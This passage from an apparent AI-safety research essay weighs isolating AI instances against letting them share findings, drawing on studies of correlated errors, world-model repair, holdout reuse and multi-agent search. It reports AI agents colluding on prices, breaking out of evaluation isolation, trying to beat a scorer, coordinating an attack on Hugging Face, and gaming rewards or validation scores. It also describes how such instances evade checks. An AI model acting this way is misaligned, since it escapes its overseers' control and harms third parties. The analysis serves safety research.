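Anthropic's pricing experiment is weaker evidence on this point. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board where each agent could see and respond to what the others had charged. The experiment leaves open whether they would have matched prices without any shared information.

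Separate copies can also make the same mistakes. In earlier software engineering research, Knight and Leveson found that programs can fail together even when separate teams develop them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for approving actions by a vote of AI validators, cites this result and warns that validators with different prompts or roles may share the weaknesses of their model family.

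Programs written by language models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found problems on which many of the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. On one problem, many programs used a slow method where a fast one existed, and all of those failed the tests with large inputs. The faults tended to concentrate within particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are also correlated across models, especially those with the same developer or base architecture. The correlation was higher for more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

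Some designs assume that separate runs fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running each small step several times and taking a vote. It first assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors, though it also considers a weaker assumption. Reliability engineers account for shared failures with the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in a study of whether different safety checks fail together. In its simplest form, the beta factor is the share of each part's failures that affect all the parts at once. If three copies each err independently on 1% of tasks, at least two err on the same task about 0.03% of the time. With a beta factor of 10%, the rate is about 0.12%, four times as high.

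If each failure does a fixed amount of damage, shared errors don't change the average harm from a large number of instances, but they do change how it is distributed. Suppose 1,000 instances each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident. If they fail independently, there is practically no chance that all 1,000 will fail together. If 10% of each instance's failures come from a cause that makes all of them fail (a beta factor of 10%), the chance is one in a million. This matters a great deal if a thousand failures at once would do far more damage than a thousand spread over several years, for example because the backup systems fail too.

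Testing is more informative because copies are alike. If they all tend to make a certain mistake, evaluators will probably see it after testing a few, and fixing it for one fixes it for all. The danger is a mistake that appears in a common real-world situation but not in the tests. Anderson describes how this could happen even if the agents don't communicate. If many agents work in the same codebase or read the same website, a single feature of it could make them all misbehave at once.

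Tan and colleagues designed an experiment that helps distinguish shared habits from learning from others. Copies of one model take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes contain two of the answers. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. The copies can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only if both choose exactly the same page title. The instructions forbid sharing answers and don't mention that the other players are copies.

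Across five models, copies that lacked an answer obtained and used one from another copy's page 17% of the time in groups of 2, 39% in groups of 16 and 56% in groups of 128. For groups of up to 16, Tan and colleagues predicted this rate from the behaviour of pairs with a median error of 2 percentage points, assuming that the copies acted independently. Different copies found the same page titles obvious, and a larger group gave each copy more chances of a match. With 64 or 128 copies, the median error was 7 points, and most models shared more than predicted because their copies had begun to respond to what many others had written. For instance, one model's copies posted answers more often after reading a page that already had many notes.

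Shared habits therefore explain most of the rise in this experiment, and learning from others adds a smaller amount in large groups. The experiment doesn't test complete separation, because the copies had a channel. But the channel was very poor, and many copies still used it without arranging anything in advance.

Drexler says that large numbers of participants hinder collusion, which makes sense if collusion fails unless nearly everyone joins in. But in the quiz, one matching page was enough, so larger groups did better. The results do support his demand for diversity. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models in one group, the rate fell below the weighted average of the two models' separate rates, because the models preferred different titles.

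Separating instances prevents them from building on one another's mistakes, but not from all making the same mistake at once. For example, if a safety check skips the folder a model would naturally choose first for saving files, a thousand separate instances will put files there on the first day. Separation only makes it less likely that any of them will go on to find the other pieces of a larger exploit. A developer who relies on separation still needs other measures against shared mistakes, such as using different models for the work and for the checks.

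### Whether separation has held

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of instances that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, according to METR, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators judged that the group reached several milestones that single agents probably wouldn't have reached even in very long runs.

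Part of the case for keeping instances separate is that some instances volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own chances at their assigned task. An isolated instance gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, because the result is lost, but in a connected group the other instances can keep the result. The earlier calculations left out this effect, which makes connected groups more capable than a count of tries would suggest.

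The investigators caution that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were. Their records also lacked a little under a tenth of the relevant agents' activity. The agents never reached their main goal, a general way past the evaluation's scorer, and some of the coordination may have distracted them more than it helped. They spent much of their effort acting on a false belief they had passed around, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that all this work did nothing to improve their scores.

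The conditions were also unusual. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed instances to look for ways to cheat, and some instances had budgets large enough to run for days. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards and wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning during the evaluation. It later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also thinks habits from training contributed.

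Given these conditions, the incident is better evidence of how easily a developer can overlook a channel than of how often ordinary instances would break out of isolation. OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service only days earlier, after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase an earlier set of messages. The people leading the outage response didn't yet know how much the agents had been communicating. The rebuilt service could still carry messages, and the agents were soon using it again.

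A smaller case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and a faulty prompt made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI identified unsanctioned actions in only 10 runs, and says it can't tell from so few events how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has since begun adding tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and checks that tasks are solvable.

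A few leaks may be enough to undo most of the benefit of separation. In the earlier example of an exploit that takes five findings, a leak that connects just 100 of the 10,000 separate instances raises the chance of completing it from 0.07% to 97%. If those 100 instances are instead split into ten groups of ten, with no contact between groups, the chance is about 4%. A developer who can't close every channel should therefore prioritize keeping connected groups small. Giving each small batch of instances its own copy of a shared service would do this, and it is much more practical than proving that the service can't carry messages.

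OpenAI's response to the incident goes well beyond separating instances. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the measures under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. For containment, the company is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and continuously testing the barriers with its own models. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. When the monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

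The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. This addresses a weakness seen in the attack, when some agents dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead. It would probably help less against a sincere tip from another instance that happens to exploit a model error, because such a tip may not contain an instruction.

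## The case for keeping the channels and limiting what passes through them

A channel that can spread an exploit can also spread news of a failed plan, so connected instances might need to make a mistake only once instead of each repeating it. On this view, a developer should keep instances connected, repair the world model whenever someone finds an error, and limit how much instances can learn about the errors that remain.

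*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a system that works roughly this way. Six AI research agents with different jobs developed a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online card game for eight players. They wrote a simulator of the game, trained the player in it, then entered it in ranked games against people. The agents never communicated directly. They shared findings only through written records, and each finding had to pass several checks before it was added. In 20 days, live games exposed faults that led to 184 fixes. Of these, 46 corrected the simulator's rules and card data, and 73 corrected mismatches in how the simulator and the live game's software described the same situation. Later versions of the player then trained on the corrected simulator.

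### Repairing a model from its counterexamples

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has a standard method for using a model's mistakes to improve it. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes an automatic version. A program can have too many possible states to check one by one, so the method starts with an abstract model that treats groups of states as one.

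Suppose engineers want to prove that a lift never moves with its doors open, but their abstract model leaves out a variable that locks the motor. The method searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and finds one in which the doors open and the motor starts. It then checks whether the full program could do this. If it could, the engineers have found a bug. If the lock prevents it, the counterexample is spurious, so the method adds the lock to the model and searches again. It continues until it finds a real bug, proves that there is none or runs out of time. Each repair stays in the model, so anyone who uses the model later avoids the same false alarm.

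The lift's abstract model allows everything the program can do and some things it can't, so its mistakes are false alarms. But the dangerous mistake in a world model is a false assurance, where the model leaves out something harmful that can happen. Searching the model won't reveal what it leaves out, so the counterexample usually has to come from the real world, after an instance has carried out a plan that was safe according to the model.

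Several AI systems already repair their models like this. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that plays the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The agent compares every result with its model's prediction. When the two differ, it abandons the rest of its plan and records the difference as a counterexample. If the model was wrong only about one object's position, the agent first tries to repair the rule for that position instead of the whole model.

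A repair can also be too narrow. *PatchWorld* (2026) describes world models written as ordinary code. A language model receives the code with up to 16 counterexamples and writes a replacement. The system then tests the replacement on a larger set of recorded events and rejects it if it does worse there, even if it handles the counterexamples. A repair can instead be too broad. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) made robot world models better at telling success from failure, but warns that making a model less optimistic doesn't necessarily repair it. A model that predicted failure more often for every plan would be less optimistic but no better at choosing between plans.

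A good repair can remove most of the exploits that come from one fault. In a task that involved steering through a door, Tian and colleagues corrected the wrong position labels in the training data and trained the world model further. The success rate of final plans rose from 0.39 to between 0.82 and 0.85, and the share of plans they classed as adversarial, meaning plans that exploit the model's errors, fell from 52% to between 3% and 5%. But they knew which labels to correct, whereas someone has to notice an unknown fault before it can be repaired.

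### A race between reuse and repair

Suppose an exploit has just entered a shared store. Let r be the number of times a day that instances use it, p the chance that any one use leads to a report, and d the number of days from the first report to the repair. It takes 1/p uses on average to produce a report, and r × d more uses take place during the repair, so

expected total uses = 1/p + r × d.

| Arrangement | Uses per day (r) | Chance of a report per use (p) | Time to repair (d) | Expected total uses |
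|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 100 | 5% | 2 days | 220 |
| Shared store, fast repair | 100 | 5% | 1 hour | 24 |
| Shared store, few reports | 100 | 0.1% | 2 days | 1,200 |
| Separate instances | 1 | 5% | 2 days | 22 |
| Separate instances, few reports | 1 | 0.1% | 2 days | 1,002 |

Repair is sufficient if the total number of uses stays below what the developer can tolerate. Without repair, 100 uses a day would come to 36,500 in a year, so even the slow repairs in the table prevent most of the damage. But at least one use always comes before the first report, so repair can't protect against an exploit that does irreversible harm the first time.

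The average number of uses before a first report, 1/p, doesn't depend on how often instances use the exploit. If each use has a 5% chance of producing a report, the first report takes about 20 uses whether or not the instances are connected. Sharing brings that report after about five hours instead of 20 days, but it adds many more uses during the repair. Sharing therefore reduces the total only if it makes each use much more likely to produce a report. For example, a shared store with a 5% chance of a report per use leads to 220 uses in total, compared with 1,002 for separate instances with a 0.1% chance.

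Sharing might well have this effect, because ten failures of the same plan suggest a fault in the model, while one can look like bad luck. But a developer could get much of this benefit by collecting every instance's results where working instances can't read them, then giving all the instances the repaired model. Corrections are therefore a better reason to pool reports and repairs than to let instances read one another's plans, and the case for sharing plans has to rest mainly on the work it saves.

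The developer also has less time if use of the exploit spreads. If the total number of uses doubles every day, the expected total by the time of the repair is (1/p) × 2ᵈ, where p is the chance that each use is reported and d is the number of days the repair takes. If p is 5%, the expected total is 80 uses for a two-day repair and 2,560 for a seven-day repair. A warning could travel through the same store as the exploit long before the repair is ready, but whether instances would heed it has to be tested.

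### Exploits that look like successes

All this depends on someone reporting the exploit. If the exploit is accidental and looks like a success, p may be zero, and instances will keep using it for as long as the model stays in service.

How serious this is depends on what the developer can measure. An agent like the one in *OPINE-World* automatically compares its predictions with results, so it can detect an error without first suspecting one. If the model predicts that a robot will reach a door and the robot hits the wall, the mismatch shows that the model is wrong. Errors in a grader are harder to detect, because a flawed grader may give a bad answer full marks and there is no second mark from the real world to compare with the first. But comparing predictions with results won't help if the harm is delayed, happens somewhere nobody is measuring, or involves something the model doesn't try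 to predict.

Ma and Wang come closest to a direct test. In one case, searching ahead in copies of the game seemed to raise their agents' player's rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 percentage points. The copies included the state of the random number generator, so the search could see what would actually happen in the game. The gain disappeared after the agents gave the copies fresh random numbers. In another case, a new version of the player won 24.2% of its simulated games, nearly double its predecessor's 12.8%, but its rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 live games. The agents traced the fall partly to weaknesses that the simulated test had hidden, and partly to the software connecting the player to the game, which failed in 18 of the 32 games.

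These were exploits or errors that looked like successes, and the system caught them. It was well placed to do so because a game of Battlegrounds ends with an unambiguous placing, a bad result harms nobody, and hundreds of live games took only two weeks. Even then, one simulated test matched the live results only because two errors cancelled out. Its late-game opponents were too strong, and it overestimated the player's own growth. The total of 184 fixes also includes only faults that live games exposed, so it doesn't measure how many remain.

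A developer can raise p by checking some apparent successes at random. If auditors compare 1% of approved plans with what happened, and recognise the exploit half the time, p is at least 0.5%. If the exploit is used 100 times a day and takes two days to repair, the expected total is about 400 uses. The reply about unreported successes therefore holds if the developer waits for instances to report problems, or if auditors have no way to see the harm, but it is much weaker if the developer audits outcomes and the harm is visible.

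### A test set as a flawed model

Since nobody can repair errors before finding them, the developer may also want to ration what instances learn about the model. The best theory of how to do this comes from statistics. A finite test set is a flawed model of a population, so a classifier that gets 80% of 10,000 test examples right might get 79.5% right in the whole population. Picking the classifier with the highest test score favours both good classifiers and lucky ones, just as picking the plan with the highest predicted score favours both good plans and overrated ones.

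Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, study how many questions a data set can answer accurately. A question might be how often a classifier is right, or how often two features occur together. Let n be the number of examples and k the number of questions. Leaving out constant factors and some logarithms, the largest error one should expect is about

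- √(log k / n) if the analyst fixes every question in advance
- √(k / n) if each question can depend on earlier exact answers
- k^(1/4) / √n if the questions can depend on earlier answers, but the answers contain suitable random noise.

With 10,000 examples, these formulas give the following errors, in percentage points.

| Number of questions | Fixed in advance | After exact answers | After noisy answers |
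|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 10 |

An error of 100 points means there is no guarantee. Because of the missing factors, the table is a guide to how fast the errors grow, not a forecast for any real test set. The missing factors could make the error with noisy answers several times larger.

The three columns correspond closely to three ways of running AI instances. If 10,000 instances each ask one question without seeing the others' answers, their questions are effectively fixed in advance. If each instance reads the earlier answers before asking, the guarantee for fixed questions no longer holds. Adding noise to the answers restores much of that guarantee while still letting the instances share them.

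Exact answers are dangerous because small chance agreements add up. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this on artificial data. The experiment used 10,000 features and a label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on fresh data. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and a *holdout set* of 10,000 more for checking. The analyst kept features that happened to agree slightly with the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but about 50% on fresh data, even though each check had added only a small error. If a different instance had run each check and shared the answer, the last instance to read the answers could have built the same classifier.

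### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also provide a remedy called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program, which computes the answer to each question on both sets. If the two answers are close, for example within 4 percentage points, the program returns the training-set answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout answer is close to it. If they are further apart, the program returns the holdout answer with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold for closeness, so that the analyst can't work out exactly what it is.

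Only questions on which the training set was misleading therefore count against the analyst's limit. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of misleading ones grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the artificial data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features useful, the analyst could still find a good classifier. They used less noise than their proof requires, which suggests that the method can work better in practice than its guarantee implies.

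A developer could copy this arrangement by giving instances a rough world model to plan with and keeping a better one behind a program. The instances would learn a little each time the two models disagreed, and a budget would limit how often that could happen. Counting disagreements across the whole group would be one way to apply a shared optimization budget without cutting any connections between instances.

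### Errors that noise can't hide

The analogy fails for many of the errors that matter most in a world model. A test set's error on any one question is usually small and due to chance, so a little noise hides it without hiding large, real differences. A structural fault in a world model is often large, and it stays the same from one query to the next. Suppose a model rates every plan that uses a certain folder as perfectly safe, although half of these plans do damage. Changing the score from 100% to 98% won't hide the fault, and enough noise to hide it would also hide the difference between safe and dangerous plans. A fresh sample exposes a classifier that was lucky on the old test set, but more queries to the world model won't expose its fault because the answers will contain the same error.

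Limiting the number of bits that pass through a channel carries over better. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything an analyst has learned from the data fits in b bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. The same bound applies to finding a fault. Suppose that, given everything an instance knows beforehand, any particular plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploiting the fault. After 10 bits of feedback, the instance's chance of choosing an exploit is at most about one in a million. After 20 bits it is at most about one in 1,000, and after 30 bits there is no guarantee. The bound doubles with each bit, as in the earlier calculations of selection. The calculation assumes that the instance has no prior idea where the fault lies, which may be wrong if its training included similar faults.

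Even yes-or-no answers use up such a budget quickly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tell an AI research agent only whether each model it submits is the best so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, or 24 bits. The one-in-a-billion chance could then rise to about 1.4%.

### What happened when researchers reused test sets

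Thousands of machine-learning researchers tuned their methods on the same few public test sets for years, yet they seem to have fooled themselves less than the theory suggests they should have. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but the classifiers kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on an old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Gains that came from exploiting quirks of the old sets should have shrunk. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes the fall largely to slight differences between the old and new pictures.

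Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Teams can see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout a contest, but scores on a hidden test set determine the winner. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores.

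Later work has mostly supported these findings, with exceptions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automatic searches for good training settings, such as how fast a model should learn. About 60% of the searches showed no overfitting of this kind. According to Bertran and colleagues, overfitting in the rest was usually mild, but a few searches ended with settings worse than the defaults. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings by their test scores. The scores were slightly too high, but the ranking of models barely changed. However, each search drew only 30 settings at random, which is less than 5 bits of selection, and no try built on an earlier one, so the experiment provides little evidence about cumulative search. Fregonara and colleagues also cite work by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned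 to the test data reached the top ranks of a set of drug-discovery leaderboards.

Bertran and colleagues studied adaptive search by AI agents based on Claude Opus. The agents developed models for eight tasks and saw their validation scores after each of up to several hundred attempts. Performance on hidden data kept pace with those scores on all eight tasks. When the agents saw only whether each attempt was an improvement, they did as well or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good methods are usually short combinations of familiar ideas. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent could match a result within 5% after reading a description of at most 32 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), however, warns that repeated search can overfit the feedback. Its research agents kept improving on the benchmarks they could see, but their gains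 on hidden ones varied.

The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. New agents that received a short description of the method, but no validation data, couldn't reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 legitimate results. Asking a new instance to reproduce a result from a short description could therefore be a useful test before sharing that result.

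But this test catches only exploits that need a lot of detail. An instruction such as "save the file in the folder that the check skips" is also very short, and a fresh instance that followed it would succeed just as well against the same check. Test sets may have survived heavy reuse because their errors are small, scattered and hard to describe, while real improvements were plentiful. That is reassuring for world models with similar errors, but much less so for a persistent fault, especially when instances can't complete their tasks honestly.

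### Whether sharing less often weakens a search

A developer could also let instances share at fixed intervals instead of continuously. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) analyses how much this slows a group down. In its problem, K agents try to find the best of several options, each with an unknown average reward. An agent learns about an option only by trying it and seeing a random reward. The agents work alone during each round, then share everything they have found before the next.

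Suppose K agents search for a fixed amount of time, divided into R rounds, and exchange information between rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the group is about K^((R−1)/R) times as fast as one agent. With 10,000 agents and no exchange, there is no guaranteed gain. One exchange makes the group about 100 times as fast, three about 1,000 times and nine about 4,000 times. About ln K rounds, or nine in this case, are enough to bring the speedup within logarithmic factors of 10,000. Tao and colleagues also prove that no method can do this in far fewer rounds. If the group must instead continue until it reaches a set level of confidence, the number of rounds it needs depends on how close the two best options are.

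Replacing constant sharing with a dozen exchanges would therefore barely weaken the group, but allowing only one or two would weaken it a great deal. This is a problem for a developer who hopes that slower sharing will stop exploits but preserve useful work, since sharing speeds up both. The result may even understate the danger, because all of Tao and colleagues' agents have to agree on the best option, while a search for an exploit needs only one instance to succeed. In the earlier example of an exploit that takes five findings, a single exchange between two large batches of instances made success very likely.

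Infrequent sharing is useful mainly because it gives reviewers time. If findings wait a week before other instances can read them, the developer has that week to compare the results with reality before other instances use the exploit. In the race between reuse and repair, this delay keeps r low until the first checks are complete.

### Review, provenance and expiry

Companies that sell shared memory have begun to build in controls. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, describes a system that keeps new memories private by default, requires review of written procedures before other agents receive them, and records each memory's owner and version. Within hours of the system's release in August 2026, several developers pointed out that its documentation described no way to correct or expire a fact that other agents had already used, or to settle a conflict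 between two agents' memories. These gaps matter because a mistake in shared memory reaches the whole team, not just one user.

Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* sets out a stricter design. An agent can propose a fact to remember but can't save it directly. A separate layer of software records where the fact came from and decides whether to accept, reject or quarantine it. Each memory can have an expiry date, and agents check facts that may have changed against an authoritative source. In Microsoft's example, an agent remembers that a project is due on December 15, although the official schedule has moved it to November 18. The agent should look up the date again before using it.

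That works because the company has an official schedule. Nobody keeps an official list of plans that are really safe, so a reviewer who wants to verify a plan needs evidence that didn't come from the faulty model. In Ma and Wang's system, for example, the agents tested each new player again before releasing it, using random numbers that they hadn't used to select it. They added this check after a candidate that gained 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points in the original tests lost 0.7 in new ones. Most released versions then played real games. When an agent overturned an old finding, it added a correction that pointed back to the original, so later readers could see how the conclusion had changed.

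Review by another AI may help, though the evidence is indirect. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate language model commented on the work of models training on tasks they had set themselves, and the system passed a summary of its comments to the next steps. This review raised the models' resistance to *memory-induced reward hacking*, in which stored experience leads a model to game its reward, in five of six cases, once from 34% to 73%, and made no difference in the sixth. Three of the six models were still less resistant than before this training. The reviewer also checked training steps rather than deciding which memories to share.

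Expiry dates are useful only if they also apply to copies. If a note expires after 30 days but an instance rewords it on day 29, the exploit survives for another month. Microsoft warns that deleting a record can leave summaries, cached copies and search indexes behind, so its design also deletes anything derived from the original. To do this, the system has to record which memories influenced each new one.

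A read-only store avoids part of the problem, because instances can use it without adding to it. The developer collects new findings separately, reviews them and publishes them in batches. Each batch counts as one round of selection, however many instances read it. In the earlier example of repeated quantilization, the ceiling on risk reached one in 1,000 after six rounds. If the developer can tolerate that risk, monthly batches would preserve the guarantee for six months, even if instances copied the store completely. The developer would then have to rebuild the store from material that doesn't descend from the earlier rounds, which requires a record of where each item came from.

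## How much sharing adds to a search

Suppose a developer gives the same task to a group of connected instances and to separate instances that spend the same total effort. If the connected group does much better, cutting its channels would sacrifice a lot of useful work. But its search must also be much stronger, which makes it more likely to reach plans that pass only because of a model error. If the two do equally well, separating the instances would sacrifice little useful work and do little to prevent such plans.

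A fair comparison of searches with and without sharing gives both the same total effort, usually counted in tokens, and the same freedom in how to use it. Few published experiments meet both conditions. Those that come closest study AI systems that write and improve computer programs, while the most striking examples of agents working together have a poor control or none.

### Finding software vulnerabilities with a forum

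In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between agents with a shared forum and separate agents. It told 45 agents with the shared forum to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents reviewed one another's reports, and another agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was valid and new. Anthropic assigned the separate agents to particular sections of the code, which is its usual method.

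With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the connected group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the group found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both.

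The group's overall advantage could therefore come from the forum or from its freedom to look wherever vulnerabilities were easiest to find. Anthropic would have needed to run 45 agents with the same instructions and no forum to separate the two effects. The comparison inside the core directories also makes the group look less efficient than it was, because it counts tokens the group used elsewhere. The group ran for much longer too, but this probably matters less, because it kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. It missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, so neither search had found every vulnerability in the code.

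This task also gives agents little reason to build on one another's discoveries. Anthropic notes that one agent's missed bug doesn't undermine another's work. Most of the search is like looking for an exploit that needs only one finding, and connected instances make that finding no faster than separate ones. The agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform separate searches.

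Agents that share a forum may still fail to pass on what matters. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups based on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups based on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time.

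Agents can also interfere with one another's work. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running two older models proposed hundreds of changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only those running Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, worked extensively on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Calculations that assume every instance reads and uses every finding therefore overstate what current groups gain from sharing, but they may become more accurate as models improve.

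### Building on other agents' mathematics

Open mathematical problems offer more scope for building on partial results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where anyone's AI agents can work on such problems. Each problem has a program that scores solutions, a leaderboard and a discussion board. Agents can download the scoring program and the best solutions so far, then improve on them. Between the site's launch in March 2026 and May, agents set new records on 11 of its 15 problems. Some improvements were tiny; the record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle, for example, changed only in the seventh decimal place.

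The largest advance was on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, so mathematicians look for arrangements with as many spheres as possible. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years before rising to 592. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, then reached 593.

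EinsteinArena's agents tried to fit 594 spheres, and the site scored each attempt by how much the spheres overlapped, with zero meaning a valid arrangement. One agent's arrangement scored 0.156, and several others improved it slightly. An agent called Alpha Omega Agents then posted a very different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others reduced its overlap by many orders of magnitude. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a formula that was easier to optimize, then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole. Rounding these produced a valid arrangement.

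Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this result. The agents reached 600 fairly easily with the same techniques, and 604 with a new construction. The first new record depended on work that another agent had posted, which KawaiiCorgi used as its starting point. The steps from 594 to 604 show less about what an open forum does by itself, because the researchers set agents to work on them.

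Bianchi and colleagues report no comparison with separate agents that spent the same effort. Such a comparison would be difficult because the site doesn't require the people who run agents to identify themselves and has no count of the tokens used. AlphaEvolve's record of 593 isn't a suitable control because it came from a different system with its own models and budget. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) mentions a later report of exact arrangements of 604 spheres from another multi-agent system, but those agents were also connected. The kissing number result shows that agents can build on strangers' discoveries over several steps, but it is unknown how much longer separate agents would have needed.

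The agents also exposed flaws in the scoring programs, which Bianchi and colleagues often had to strengthen to keep out invalid solutions and numerical errors. In the sphere problem, the refinement that led towards a real record also produced invalid arrangements whose overlaps could be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect, so the researchers rewrote the scoring program to use 80 digits.

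### Evolutionary search at an equal budget

Evolutionary program search allows a better-controlled comparison. A system keeps an archive of programs, shows some of them to a language model, asks for an improvement, tests the result and repeats. Each request works much like a new instance reading a shared memory store. The control is to ask the model for many programs without showing it the archive, and keep the best.

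Most earlier studies let both methods write the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favours evolution. They analysed the logs of 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary methods. Writing a program with the archive took nearly six times as many tokens on average as writing one from scratch, because the model had to read earlier programs first.

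When evolution and fresh attempts had the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method and narrowly lost another. It won the other three by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving it on this problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

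The choice of model matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution did better by an average of 30% on the other three tasks. On Cloudcast, a data-transfer planning task, its lead was over 50%, compared with at most 5% with GPT-5 mini, the model in the main experiment.

A small lead in score over independent sampling can represent a great deal of search. Oved and colleagues report how much the best score from independent sampling rose the last time they doubled the number of samples. If we assume that each further doubling adds the same percentage, we can estimate how many doublings, each equal to one bit of selection, independent sampling would need to catch up.

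| Task (with GPT-5 mini) | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples | Further doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | almost none | 100 or more |
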